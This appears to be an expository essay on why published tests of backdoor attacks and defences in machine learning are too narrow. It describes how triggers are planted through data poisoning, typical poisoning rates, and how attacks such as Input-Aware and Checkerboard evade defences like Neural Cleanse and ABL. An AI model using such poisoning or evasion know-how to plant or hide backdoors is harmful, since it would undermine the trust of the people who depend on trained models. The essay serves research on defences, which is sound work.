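# Why Tests of Backdoor Attacks and Defences in Machine Learning Are Often Insufficient

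## How backdoor attacks and defences are tested

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. The attacker can interfere with the training data, the training process or the finished weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A backdoor defence is any method meant to prevent, detect or remove the tampering.

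Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a traffic-sign detector that mistook about 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them for speed-limit signs. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. A user who checked the model on clean pictures would have found nothing wrong, so researchers who study backdoors have to plant them on purpose and measure the effects.

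### One experiment from start to finish

Most of these measurements follow the same routine. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers most often run it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, dogs and ships. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

To test a new defence, an experimenter might first play the attacker. They pick a trigger, such as a white square three pixels wide in the bottom right corner, and a target label, such as "aeroplane". They stamp the square on 2,500 randomly chosen training images, 5% of the set, and change the labels of those images to "aeroplane". They leave the other 47,500 images unchanged and train an ordinary image classifier on all 50,000.

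The classifier now learns both what the ten classes look like and that a white square means "aeroplane". The second is much easier to learn. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tracked the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. For six of them, the loss on the altered images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

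The experimenter then measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of the 10,000 untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of images with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure ASR, the experimenter stamps the square on the 9,000 test images that don't show an aeroplane and counts how many the model classifies as aeroplanes. Images of real aeroplanes are left out because a correct answer would look like a successful attack. The experimenter then applies the defence and takes both measurements again.

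The results might look like this. Every number in the table is invented.

| Model (invented results) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no defence | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Backdoored model, no defence | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Backdoored model, after an older defence | 91.5% | 31.0% |
| Backdoored model, after the new defence | 90.7% | 4.0% |
| Clean control model, after the new defence | 91.0% | 0.9% |

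The starting accuracy is realistic, as *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.65% for a common network trained normally on CIFAR-10. In the invented results, the new defence cuts the number of hijacked images from 8,820 to 360 but causes 250 extra mistakes on clean ones. The older defence is the baseline, the earlier method that a paper compares with its own. The last row is a clean control model, which has no working backdoor but goes through the same defence. It loses 2.6 points of accuracy, so nearly all of the damage comes from the defence itself and would occur in any model.

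Besides these two scores, some papers report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, because a defence can stop the model from labelling these images as aeroplanes while it still gives them another wrong label. Some papers combine the fall in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy into a single number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER).

A single run is also weak evidence for any of these figures. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, so a new seed produces a different set of 2,500 altered images. Wu and colleagues note that attack results often vary widely when experimenters repeat a test with a new random selection.

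### What the attacker changes and controls

The relabelling makes the example a dirty-label attack. Anyone who looked through the aeroplane class would find dogs and ships in it. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so the attacker can put the trigger only on pictures that already show aeroplanes. This is harder, because the network can learn to recognise those pictures by the wings and ignore the trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), attackers usually solve this by first distorting the pictures so that their ordinary features help less and the network has to rely on the trigger.

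Clean labels also limit the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of aeroplanes, so a rate of 5% would mean altering half of them. CIFAR-100 spreads the same total number of images over 100 classes, so altering an entire class gives a rate of only 1%.

Abad and colleagues found that the most common poisoning rates in the literature are 1% and 5%, but attacks can succeed with far less. Li and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different rates, and four had an ASR of nearly 100% at a rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues raised ASR above 90% by adding about 50 pictures to a face-recognition set of some 600,000.

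How much the attacker can do besides altering data depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what attacker and defender know, hold and can change. The survey by Li and colleagues describes three situations:

- The user trains on somebody else's dataset. The attacker controls the data and nothing more, while the user can still clean the data, change the training or repair the model.
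- The user sends data to an outside platform for training. The attacker can now tamper with the data and the training, and the user can work only on the model that comes back.
- The user takes a finished model from somebody else. The attacker may have changed anything in it. A user who has the model's files can still modify it, but one who merely rents access can only screen the inputs and outputs.

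Four attacks recur in the literature, and they differ in which of these situations they need. BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed pattern on some training images and changes their labels, as in the example above. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, overlays a faint picture on the whole image instead. Each altered image is $x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original, $k$ is the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version) and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. An attacker can carry out either attack by adding altered examples to a dataset, although Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer.

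The other two attacks assume that the attacker runs the training. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced Input-Aware, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image. A few months later, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) proposed an attack of the same name that bends the image very slightly instead of adding anything to it. People seldom notice the change, but a network easily learns it.

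### Where defences step in

Researchers classify defences by when they act. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act on the finished model, about a third act during training, and few act before training.

Before training, the defender can filter out suspicious data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes activation clustering, which groups the examples of each class by the internal activity they produce in a network and treats a small, separate cluster as poisoned. The method is hard to classify by stage because it needs a network already trained on the suspect data. Wu and colleagues place it before training in their text but after training in their table.

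Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), developed by Li and colleagues, relies on how quickly networks learn triggers during training. When the loss on an example falls below a threshold, ABL pushes it back up, but the loss on poisoned examples drops so fast that it ends up below the threshold anyway. ABL then takes the examples with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the data, and trains the network to increase its loss on them, so that it unlearns the link between trigger and label.

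After training, the defender usually needs a small set of clean images. The main methods are these:

- Fine-tuning trains the suspect model a little further on the clean images, in the hope that the backdoor fades.
- Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor lives there. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, follow it with fine-tuning.
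- Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searches for the smallest pattern that would turn every image into a given label, repeats this for each label, and flags any label whose pattern is abnormally small.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD), by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then trains the original so that its inner layers respond to the same parts of an image as the teacher's do.

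Once a model is in use, a defence can still screen each input as it arrives. STRIP, a widely used method, overlays other images on the input and checks how the prediction changes. Predictions for an ordinary image vary widely across the overlays, so if the prediction stays the same, the input probably contains a trigger.

Each of these defences relies on an assumption about how backdoors behave, and an attack that violates the assumption can evade the defence. Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that triggers the backdoor on all images. The Input-Aware attack has no such pattern, and Nguyen and Tran report that their backdoored models passed the Neural Cleanse test. A good result against BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop other attacks.

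Li and colleagues compared NAD with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which searches along a path between two sets of weights for a model without the backdoor. They gave all four methods the same 5% of the clean training data.

| Published results | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
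| ASR, Blended | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| ASR, average of six attacks | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Clean accuracy, average of six attacks | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.50% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

The defences MCR and NAD score the same against the BadNets attack but differ by 60 points against the Blended attack. A researcher who tested only BadNets would have concluded that the two defences were equally good.

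Fine-Pruning appears useless against BadNets in this table, but Liu and colleagues, who tested it on other networks and tasks, reported attack success rates as low as 0% in some cases, with a loss of 0.4% in clean accuracy. The NAD paper suggests that Fine-Pruning failed in its tests because it used a small network, whose last convolutional layer has so few neurons that clean and backdoor behaviour share them. If that is right, the choice of network alone can determine whether a defence appears to work very well or not at all.

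The table itself has a weakness, because NAD's main hyperparameter (a setting that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn) has a different value for each attack. A real defender could not choose the value this way without knowing which attack to expect.

### The diagnosis

A claim that a defence works thus depends on the attacks, networks, datasets and baselines used to test it. *BackdoorBench*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Wu, Chen and colleagues that introduced a shared library of attacks and defences, argued that evaluations of new methods are "often insufficient", with comparisons against few earlier methods and on few models and datasets. It gave as "possible reasons" the rapid development of new methods, the diversity of settings (such as different threat models) and the difficulty of implementing or reproducing earlier work.

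The abstract of the 2022 paper is firmer than its introduction. It calls the evaluations "unthorough" and says this is "mainly due to" the three reasons. The extended 2024 version keeps the cautious introduction, but its abstract omits the pace of research and uses the other two reasons to explain a slightly different problem, the lack of a standard benchmark.

The three reasons are best read as informed guesses, because Wu and colleagues do not measure them in either version. They do not count how many papers test too narrowly, or check whether narrow testing goes with haste, unusual threat models or missing code. Their closest evidence comes from their own work. They report leaving some methods out of the library because these had too many steps and hyperparameters, or gave results too random to reproduce. Since they had implemented many other methods, their experience makes the third reason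 plausible, but it does not show how often the same trouble stopped other researchers from running a comparison.

Another explanation is that defences are tested against attackers who never adapt. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Liu and colleagues did this in 2018 when they built a backdoor that uses the same neurons as the model's normal behaviour, so that plain pruning could no longer remove it. Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defences this way, although about 58% of the papers they counted consider an adaptive attacker.

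Tests are also often insufficient because the usual scores don't cover every important effect of a defence. A defence can bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero but still damage models that never had a backdoor, or be too slow to use. Papers often leave out the figures that would reveal these problems.

The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. Shared code would help a researcher who cannot get an earlier method to run. It would do much less to fix tests in which the attacker never adapts to the defence, because the attacks in a library were all written before the defence being tested.

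## How narrow published tests are, and whether the pace of research explains it

Wu and colleagues identified narrow testing as a problem but didn't count how often it occurs. Abad and colleagues later did so for defences. They collected all 181 papers on backdoor defences that nine leading conferences published from 2018 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five cover AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which were published elsewhere, because only one other defence is used as a baseline more often.

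They went through all 183 papers by hand and recorded in a spreadsheet each paper's datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates, baselines and scores, along with what the defender is assumed to know and be able to do. The sample leaves out journals, smaller conferences and papers that only propose an attack. Wu and colleagues complained about tests of both new attacks and new defences, so these figures cover only the part of their complaint about defences.

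### What a typical test includes

Researchers usually test a new defence on three datasets and one to three types of network, against one to five attacks, and compare it with five or six earlier defences. They rarely use more than six datasets. Abad and colleagues cite four papers that do not compare their defence with any other.

The survey counts each family of networks as one "type". All sizes and variants of ResNet, a standard design for image classifiers, are one type, so a paper could test three networks and still cover only one type.

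Five or six baselines is more than one would expect from the complaint about "few earlier methods". The bigger problem seems to be that researchers keep making the same choices. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset, ResNets are the most common networks, and BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks. Few papers try vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Three datasets could be enough if they differed sufficiently, and adding more sets of tiny photographs would help little. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend variety over number, with simple and complex datasets, networks from different families, and both old and recent attacks.

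Their most striking figure needs a correction. They write in the introduction that over 73% of defences are evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, but in the conclusion that 73% are evaluated *only* on those two. The word "only" can't be right, because they also report that most defences use three datasets, and a paper limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10 uses at most two. This holds even if "most" just means that three is the most common number. If 73% of papers used one or two datasets, one of those numbers would account for at least 36.5% of papers, and only 27% would use three or more.

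The 73% would therefore include any paper that tested on CIFAR-10 before moving to harder tests, which makes the figure much weaker evidence of narrow testing. A better sign is that only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Even this figure probably exaggerates the problem a little, because some of the surveyed defences protect models that process text or other data, for which ImageNet-1K is useless.

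Narrow tests matter because their results often don't hold for other datasets or attacks. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences, many that worked on small images failed on ImageNet-1K. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which proposes a defence called HARVEY, compared defences on a ResNet-18. All of them stopped attacks that use a small patch, such as BadNets, but they did worse against less visible attacks such as Blended and WaNet.

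### The case for pace

Wu and colleagues blame narrow testing partly on the pace of research. They describe an arms race in which other researchers soon defeat or evade each new method. *BackFed*, a benchmark paper, describes the same race over attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data.

A defence can fail only a year after publication against an attack that its original tests could not have included. PoisonSpot (Hailemariam and Eshete, CCS 2025) looks for clean-label poisoning by tracking how each training example influences the model. A year later, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented a clean-label attack that adds a faint checkerboard pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. PoisonSpot caught one of the 20 altered images and wrongly flagged about 74% of the clean ones.

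The number of possible comparisons has also grown very quickly. The table below uses the survey's yearly counts, with STRIP and Fine-Pruning added. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Year | New defences | Earlier defences in the survey | Share covered by six baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 9 | – | – |
| 2021 | 15 | 9 | 67% |
| 2022 | 24 | 24 | 25% |
| 2023 | 51 | 48 | 13% |
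| 2024 | 48 | 99 | 6% |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 36 | 147 | 4% |

In 2021, a researcher who compared a new defence with six others could cover two thirds of the earlier work in the sample. By 2024, six comparisons covered only 6%. Researchers don't need to compare a defence with every earlier one, since some defences screen inputs and others repair models. But choosing which six to compare has clearly become harder, and these nine conferences alone published about one new defence a week in 2023 and 2024.

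The yearly count seems to have levelled off since then. The 2025 count is incomplete because NeurIPS had not yet taken place, but without NeurIPS the totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 34, 36 and 36. Researchers still have a large and growing number of earlier defences to deal with, but that number is no longer growing faster every year.

### What thorough testing would cost

Each combination of defence, attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate needs its own run, so testing on two networks instead of one doubles the number of runs.

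Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), or about an hour and a half per run. They used five attacks, four networks, three datasets and four poisoning rates, which makes 240 combinations for each defence. The times below are rough estimates that apply their average time per run to larger and smaller tests.

| What a researcher tests in all 240 combinations | Runs | Estimated time on one GPU |
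|---|---|---|
| One new defence | 240 | 15 days |
| One new defence and six baselines | 1,680 | 102 days |
| All 183 defences | 43,920 | about 7 years |
| All 183 defences, ten runs of each combination | 439,200 | about 73 years |

These estimates are probably too low. The average leaves out runs that hit a time limit and all runs of two defences, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. Several runs on ImageNet-1K reached limits of 10 or 24 hours without finishing, and some failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. On the other hand, a few of the 240 combinations are impossible, since a clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K can't alter more than about 0.1% of the images.

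The study, including preparation and failed attempts, used up a year's allocation for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. No single paper can test everything, but the second row of the table is closer to what a good paper would need. A lab with eight GPUs could finish those tests in about two weeks, which is manageable for a large group but hard for a small one.

The computing time that tests need is also a separate explanation from pace. It leads researchers to prefer small images and small networks, and would do so in a slow-moving field too, because a run on ImageNet-1K would take just as long if nobody published another defence for two years. A fast pace makes this worse because each new attack or defence adds more combinations to test.

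### Pressure to publish

The last argument for pace as an explanation is that researchers hurry because their careers depend on it. Abad and colleagues write that the growing number of defences "reflects broader pressure to publish rapidly", often at the expense of thorough experiments. They do not measure this pressure, and the data in their spreadsheet could not be used to measure it. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) makes the same argument about AI research in general, also without establishing it as a finding. It blames a "publish or perish" culture for researchers who put quantity first and submit unfinished work to get free feedback from reviewers.

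There is better evidence that researchers *feel* under pressure. In a 2025 survey by the scientific publisher Elsevier, reported by InPublishing, 68% of researchers said the pressure to publish was greater than two or three years before, and only 45% said they had enough time for research. But the survey covered all the sciences, and researchers can feel more pressure without running worse experiments.

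*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) found that the number of AI publications had grown almost exponentially over a decade. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth in computer science preprints between 2022 and 2025 came mostly from more people publishing, rather than from higher average output per person. The rise in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth when each coauthor was given an equal share of the credit for a paper.

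So the literature could become unmanageable even if nobody worked faster than before, because more people working on backdoors would produce more rival methods for each researcher to deal with. This version of the argument that pace explains narrow tests doesn't depend on pressure to publish, and it is better supported by evidence.

Mean output rose by 41.3% among people who published in both 2021 and 2025, but a large number of newcomers with few papers held the overall average down. Some of that rise may reflect seniority, as these people were four years further into their careers. The rise was also very uneven. Li, Niu and colleagues looked separately at researchers who had been in the top 5% by number of first-author papers in 2018–2020 and were still publishing. A minority of very productive authors pulled this group's mean output up by about a third between 2021 and 2025, while the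 median stayed at two papers a year.

None of these studies looks at backdoor research on its own, and there seems to be no direct evidence that pressure to publish has narrowed its tests. Such evidence wouldn't be very hard to get. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey in which 67% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted to selective reporting, and suggests that machine learning could easily run a similar one. A survey of backdoor researchers could ask which experiments they had skipped and whether a deadline was the reason.

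### Why the same old methods keep coming back

Papers miss much more than the methods that came out while the researchers were finishing their own work, which are the ones one would expect them to miss if pace were the main problem. Abad and colleagues' survey runs to 2025, yet they found that the newest of the five most common baselines is ABL, from 2021. They also name SIG, a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over images of the target class, as the newest of the five most common attacks. They date it to 2021, but Barni, Kallas and Tondi published it in 2019. None of the five attacks seems to be newer than 2021.

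Part of this lag comes from how the methods are counted. A ranking over the whole period favours older methods because they have had more chances to appear. A defence from 2021 could have served as a baseline in 159 papers from later years in the sample, and a defence from 2023 in only 84. A ranking for 2025 alone would be a fairer test. Abad and colleagues don't give one, but it could be calculated from their spreadsheet, which records the year and baselines of every paper. They also say that only a small fraction of defences are tested against recent attacks, which suggests that the lag is at least partly real.

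The pace of research is a poor explanation for the rest of this narrowness. A researcher who has time for only six baselines could still pick six recent ones. Lack of time explains the choice of older methods only if they are quicker to use.

The choice matters because newer attacks can be much stronger. When Yang and colleagues let each attack alter only 20 training images in CIFAR-10, SIG had an attack success rate of 0.36% and Checkerboard had 95.72%. They chose a setting that suits Checkerboard, their own attack, so this isn't a fair ranking of the two. But it shows that a defence could stop SIG without having been tested against a strong clean-label attack at a very low poisoning rate. The defence ABL left Checkerboard with a success rate of 97.63% because the loss on the altered images did not fall fast enough for ABL to identify them.

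Old attacks are still useful in tests, as long as they aren't the only ones used. They let readers compare a new paper with earlier ones, and they expose defences that fail at easy tasks. In one of the survey's own experiments, a defence from 2023 left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8%.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues say they tested defences mainly on CIFAR-10 because they were "following prior work" and because most existing defences support that dataset. This is sensible for one paper, but it encourages later papers to do the same. People who develop attacks use CIFAR-10 because the defences run on it, and people who develop defences use it because the attacks have results on it. This could continue even if researchers were not in a hurry.

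Sometimes tests are narrow because the defence software can't handle other datasets or larger ones. *BadBone* (2026), a paper on backdoors in large pretrained image models, tested a defence called ABS only on CIFAR-10 because the available version works on nothing else. Yang and colleagues also wanted to test defences on 100 classes from ImageNet, but one of them, PoisonSpot, needed over 100 gigabytes of memory even for CIFAR-10, so they had to leave it out of the larger test.

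Yang and colleagues also show that broad testing is possible in a fast-moving field. They ran their attack against 19 defences, compared it with nine other attacks on four datasets, and averaged their results over five runs. They tried it on ResNets and transformers. One paper is little evidence of how broad tests usually are, but this one came out in 2026, when there were more earlier methods to consider than ever.

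Other recent work covers many attacks but few datasets and types of network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests its defence against ten attacks, four of them from 2023 or later. It calls all ten "state-of-the-art", including BadNets, which was nine years old. The main experiments use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with a different network for each. The aim was to show that the defence works across architectures, but both networks belong to the ResNet family and would count as one type in the survey. Because the dataset and the network change together, readers can't tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

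A direct test of the pace explanation is whether papers became narrower as the field got busier. Abad and colleagues don't report this for datasets, attacks or baselines. The trends they do report point mildly the other way, since researchers have used more varied kinds of data in recent years and more papers now report how the defence affects a clean model.

Reviewers may also shape these choices. A researcher who expects a reviewer to ask for BadNets on CIFAR-10 will run that experiment first, and may have no computing time left for anything unusual. This is plausible, but the available evidence on reviewing is only loosely related. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) sorts reviewers' criticisms into categories that include weak baselines, too few datasets and the use of only toy datasets. Reviewers at ICLR, one of the nine conferences in the survey, have therefore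 objected to narrow tests at least sometimes.

Reviewers also seem to be asking for more experiments than they used to. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), requests for more experiments made up a larger share of the criticisms in reviews for ICLR 2027 than in those for 2020–2022, while complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%. This could push researchers towards broader tests, or only towards more of the usual ones. To find out, someone would have to read reviews of backdoor papers and check which attacks and datasets the reviewers asked for by name.

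## The view that papers assume different threat models and settings

Extra experiments are useful only if readers can compare the results with those of earlier papers, and often they can't. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoor research, ended by noting that the field lacked controlled comparisons. Two years later, Wu and colleagues gave diverse settings, "e.g., different threat models", as one possible reason why papers test so narrowly.

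This explanation mixes two separate problems. Sometimes papers assume different attackers or defenders, so their results apply to different questions. Other times the threat model is the same, but the researchers trained their networks differently, tested on different classes or used different triggers. There can be good reasons for differences in threat model, but these differences in set-up are mostly arbitrary, and researchers could remove them by agreeing on a standard.

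### Threat models and set-ups

Attackers differ mainly in how much they control. Of the 20 attacks in the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, 12 require control of only the data, and seven require control of the training as well. Wu and colleagues list the remaining attack, Marksman, in both categories.

Defences differ in what they require the defender to have. NAD needs the finished model and some clean images. ABL needs the suspect training set and control over training, but no clean images. CLP, a pruning method, needs only the model. Abad and colleagues found that other defences rely on examples of poisoned data, or on spare models that the defender often has to train from scratch.

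Testing a defence against an attack can be misleading when the two assume different threat models, as the defence ABL and the attack WaNet do. In WaNet, the attacker trains the model, so the victim cannot use ABL, which works during training. Testing ABL against WaNet therefore requires assuming a different attacker, who publishes the altered images and lets the victim do the training. A good result in that test doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Abad and colleagues included both WaNet and ABL in their experiments, and they acknowledge that they "do not follow a specific threat model".

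An arbitrary difference can matter just as much. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger is a patch three pixels wide, and it succeeded 86% of the time. When they replaced the patch's image with one from another attack, shrunk to the same size, the success rate fell to 2%. The attacker had the same knowledge and powers in both tests, so two papers could report these numbers for the same attack under the same threat model, and a reader would not know why they differed.

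### Four attacks in one framework

The patch test was a small part of a larger experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four published attacks in a single framework to find out how much each attack's success depended on the set-up in its original paper. All four alter training images and leave their labels unchanged, but only two are backdoor attacks. The other two use no trigger and make the model misclassify one image, the target, which the attacker chooses in advance and never modifies.

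- Feature collision (FC, no trigger) changes a training image until the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the target.
- Convex polytope (CP, no trigger) creates several altered images whose internal representations surround that of the target.
- The clean-label backdoor (CLBD) distorts images so that they are harder to recognise and then adds a patch as the trigger.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor (HTBD) works like FC, but the altered images imitate an image that carries the trigger patch. The patch itself never appears in the training data.

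FC finds each altered image by solving

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\|x - x_b\|^2,$$

where $x_b$ is the original training image, $x_t$ is the target and $f$ is the network's internal representation. The first term pulls the altered image towards the target inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like the original. If the network learns to call the altered image a frog, it will probably call the target a frog too.

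The baseline tests followed the original papers closely, and those papers had little in common:

| Baseline set-up | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | No trigger | No trigger | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Altered images | 50 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Images the victim trains on | 50,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Victim's network | AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 | Narrow ResNet | Modified AlexNet |
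| What the victim trains | Whole network, already trained once | Last layer only | Whole network from scratch | Last layer only |

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran each test 100 times, choosing the target image and classes at random each time. They then changed the set-up one component at a time. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Set-up | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
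|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (as baseline) | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller changes to each image | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network first trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (as baseline) | 2% |

"Standard training" here means rescaling the pixel values (normalisation), randomly flipping and cropping the training images (augmentation), and adjusting the weights with an optimiser called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most people who train image classifiers do all three. The FC and CP papers used a different optimiser, Adam.

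Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that SGD makes models much harder to poison, but their figures support this only for the convex polytope (CP) attack. With normalisation, augmentation and Adam, CP succeeded 37% of the time, and switching to SGD cut this to 12% (the main text gives 19% for the same test). The feature collision (FC) attack went from 42% with Adam to 51% with SGD, a rise that could easily be chance. FC's fall from 92% must therefore come mostly from normalisation and augmentation.

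In the last row of the table, FC, CP and HTBD do worse because they tune their images to the internal representation $f$ of one network, and another network has a different $f$. CLBD does no worse because its baseline already used one network to make the altered images and another as the victim.

Patch size also affected the results. HTBD fell from 69% with its original eight-pixel-wide patch to 20% with a three-pixel-wide one, while CLBD rose from 86% with its original three-pixel patch to 100% with an eight-pixel one. The two attacks were 17 points apart with their original patches, but 31 points apart when both used the larger patch and 66 when both used the smaller one.

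The criticism of the class pairs used to test FC and CP is weaker than it sounds. The FC paper mostly tried to get aeroplanes classified as frogs, and the CP paper used only frogs and ships. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates "change dramatically" with random pairs of classes, but both rates rose, from 80% to 92% for FC and from 83% to 88% for CP. The original pairs were, if anything, slightly harder, so there is no sign that anyone picked them to make the attacks look better.

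### The same test for everyone

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and a backdoor trigger must be a patch five pixels wide. In the transfer tests, the victim takes a network trained on other data and retrains only the last layer. The attacker either knows this network or must use a different one. In the other tests, the victim trains a network from scratch. The benchmark adds two newer attacks without triggers, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, and a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes.

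| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known network | Tiny ImageNet, unknown network | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC (no trigger) | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| CP (no trigger) | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope (no trigger) | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
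| Witches' Brew (no trigger) | – | – | 26.0 | – | – | 32.0 |
| CLBD (backdoor) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| HTBD (backdoor) | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Neither backdoor attack succeeded more than 10% of the time in any column. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for some of the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, such as 2% instead of 10% for HTBD with a known network. FC succeeded more often than CP on Tiny ImageNet with a known network, but less often on CIFAR-10.

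Both backdoor attacks in the benchmark keep the labels correct and have to hide their changes within a tight limit. Attackers who can change labels do far better, sometimes with only a few hundred altered images, so the result does not mean that backdoors are mostly harmless. It shows that the 86% and 69% figures applied to these two attacks in particular laboratory conditions, and that readers could not have predicted from them how the attacks would do elsewhere.

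### How many of the differences were arbitrary

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the variations between papers "for the most part do not correspond to differences in threat models". If they are right, a common standard could remove most of the problem.

Schwarzschild and colleagues' own overview of the four papers only partly supports the claim. It records whether each paper used normalisation, augmentation and SGD, which are matters of set-up. But it also records whether the attacker knows the victim's network, whether the victim trains all or only part of the network, and how much the attacker may change an image. These are assumptions about the attacker and the victim. The limit on changes, for instance, depends on how carefully somebody will look at the data. The FC paper set no fixed limit, and in one example its method made a cat unrecognisable, although the paper called the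 attack "clean-label". Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that the choice between transfer learning and training from scratch belongs to the threat model. At least as many items in the overview concern threat models as concern set-up.

The size of the effects makes the claim more plausible. Standard training alone lowered the four attacks' scores by 41 to 85 points, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking, and no threat model requires the victim to be unaware of augmentation.

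The choice of attacks also favours the claim. Schwarzschild and colleagues deliberately picked attacks that only alter data and that all try to make the model assign inputs to a chosen wrong class. This excluded attacks in which the attacker runs the training, such as WaNet and Input-Aware, so the wider literature must contain more real differences in threat model than these four papers do.

The experiments show that readers can't directly compare published numbers. They don't support Wu and colleagues' explanation that researchers test against few earlier methods because settings differ, since a researcher can always rerun an old attack in a new set-up. The CP paper did compare CP with FC, but it held CP to a fixed limit on the change to each pixel and FC only to a penalty for large changes. Diverse settings therefore explain unfair comparisons better than missing ones.

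### Why the poisoning rate is a poor common measure

Researchers often try to compare attacks fairly by giving them the same poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this works by letting each attack alter 1% of the training images while they varied the size of the training set. They kept all other settings as in each attack's baseline.

| Success rate at a fixed 1% | 500 images, 5 altered | 5,000 images, 50 altered | 50,000 images, 500 altered |
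|---|---|---|---|
| FC (no trigger) | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| CP (no trigger) | 100% | 88% | 26% |
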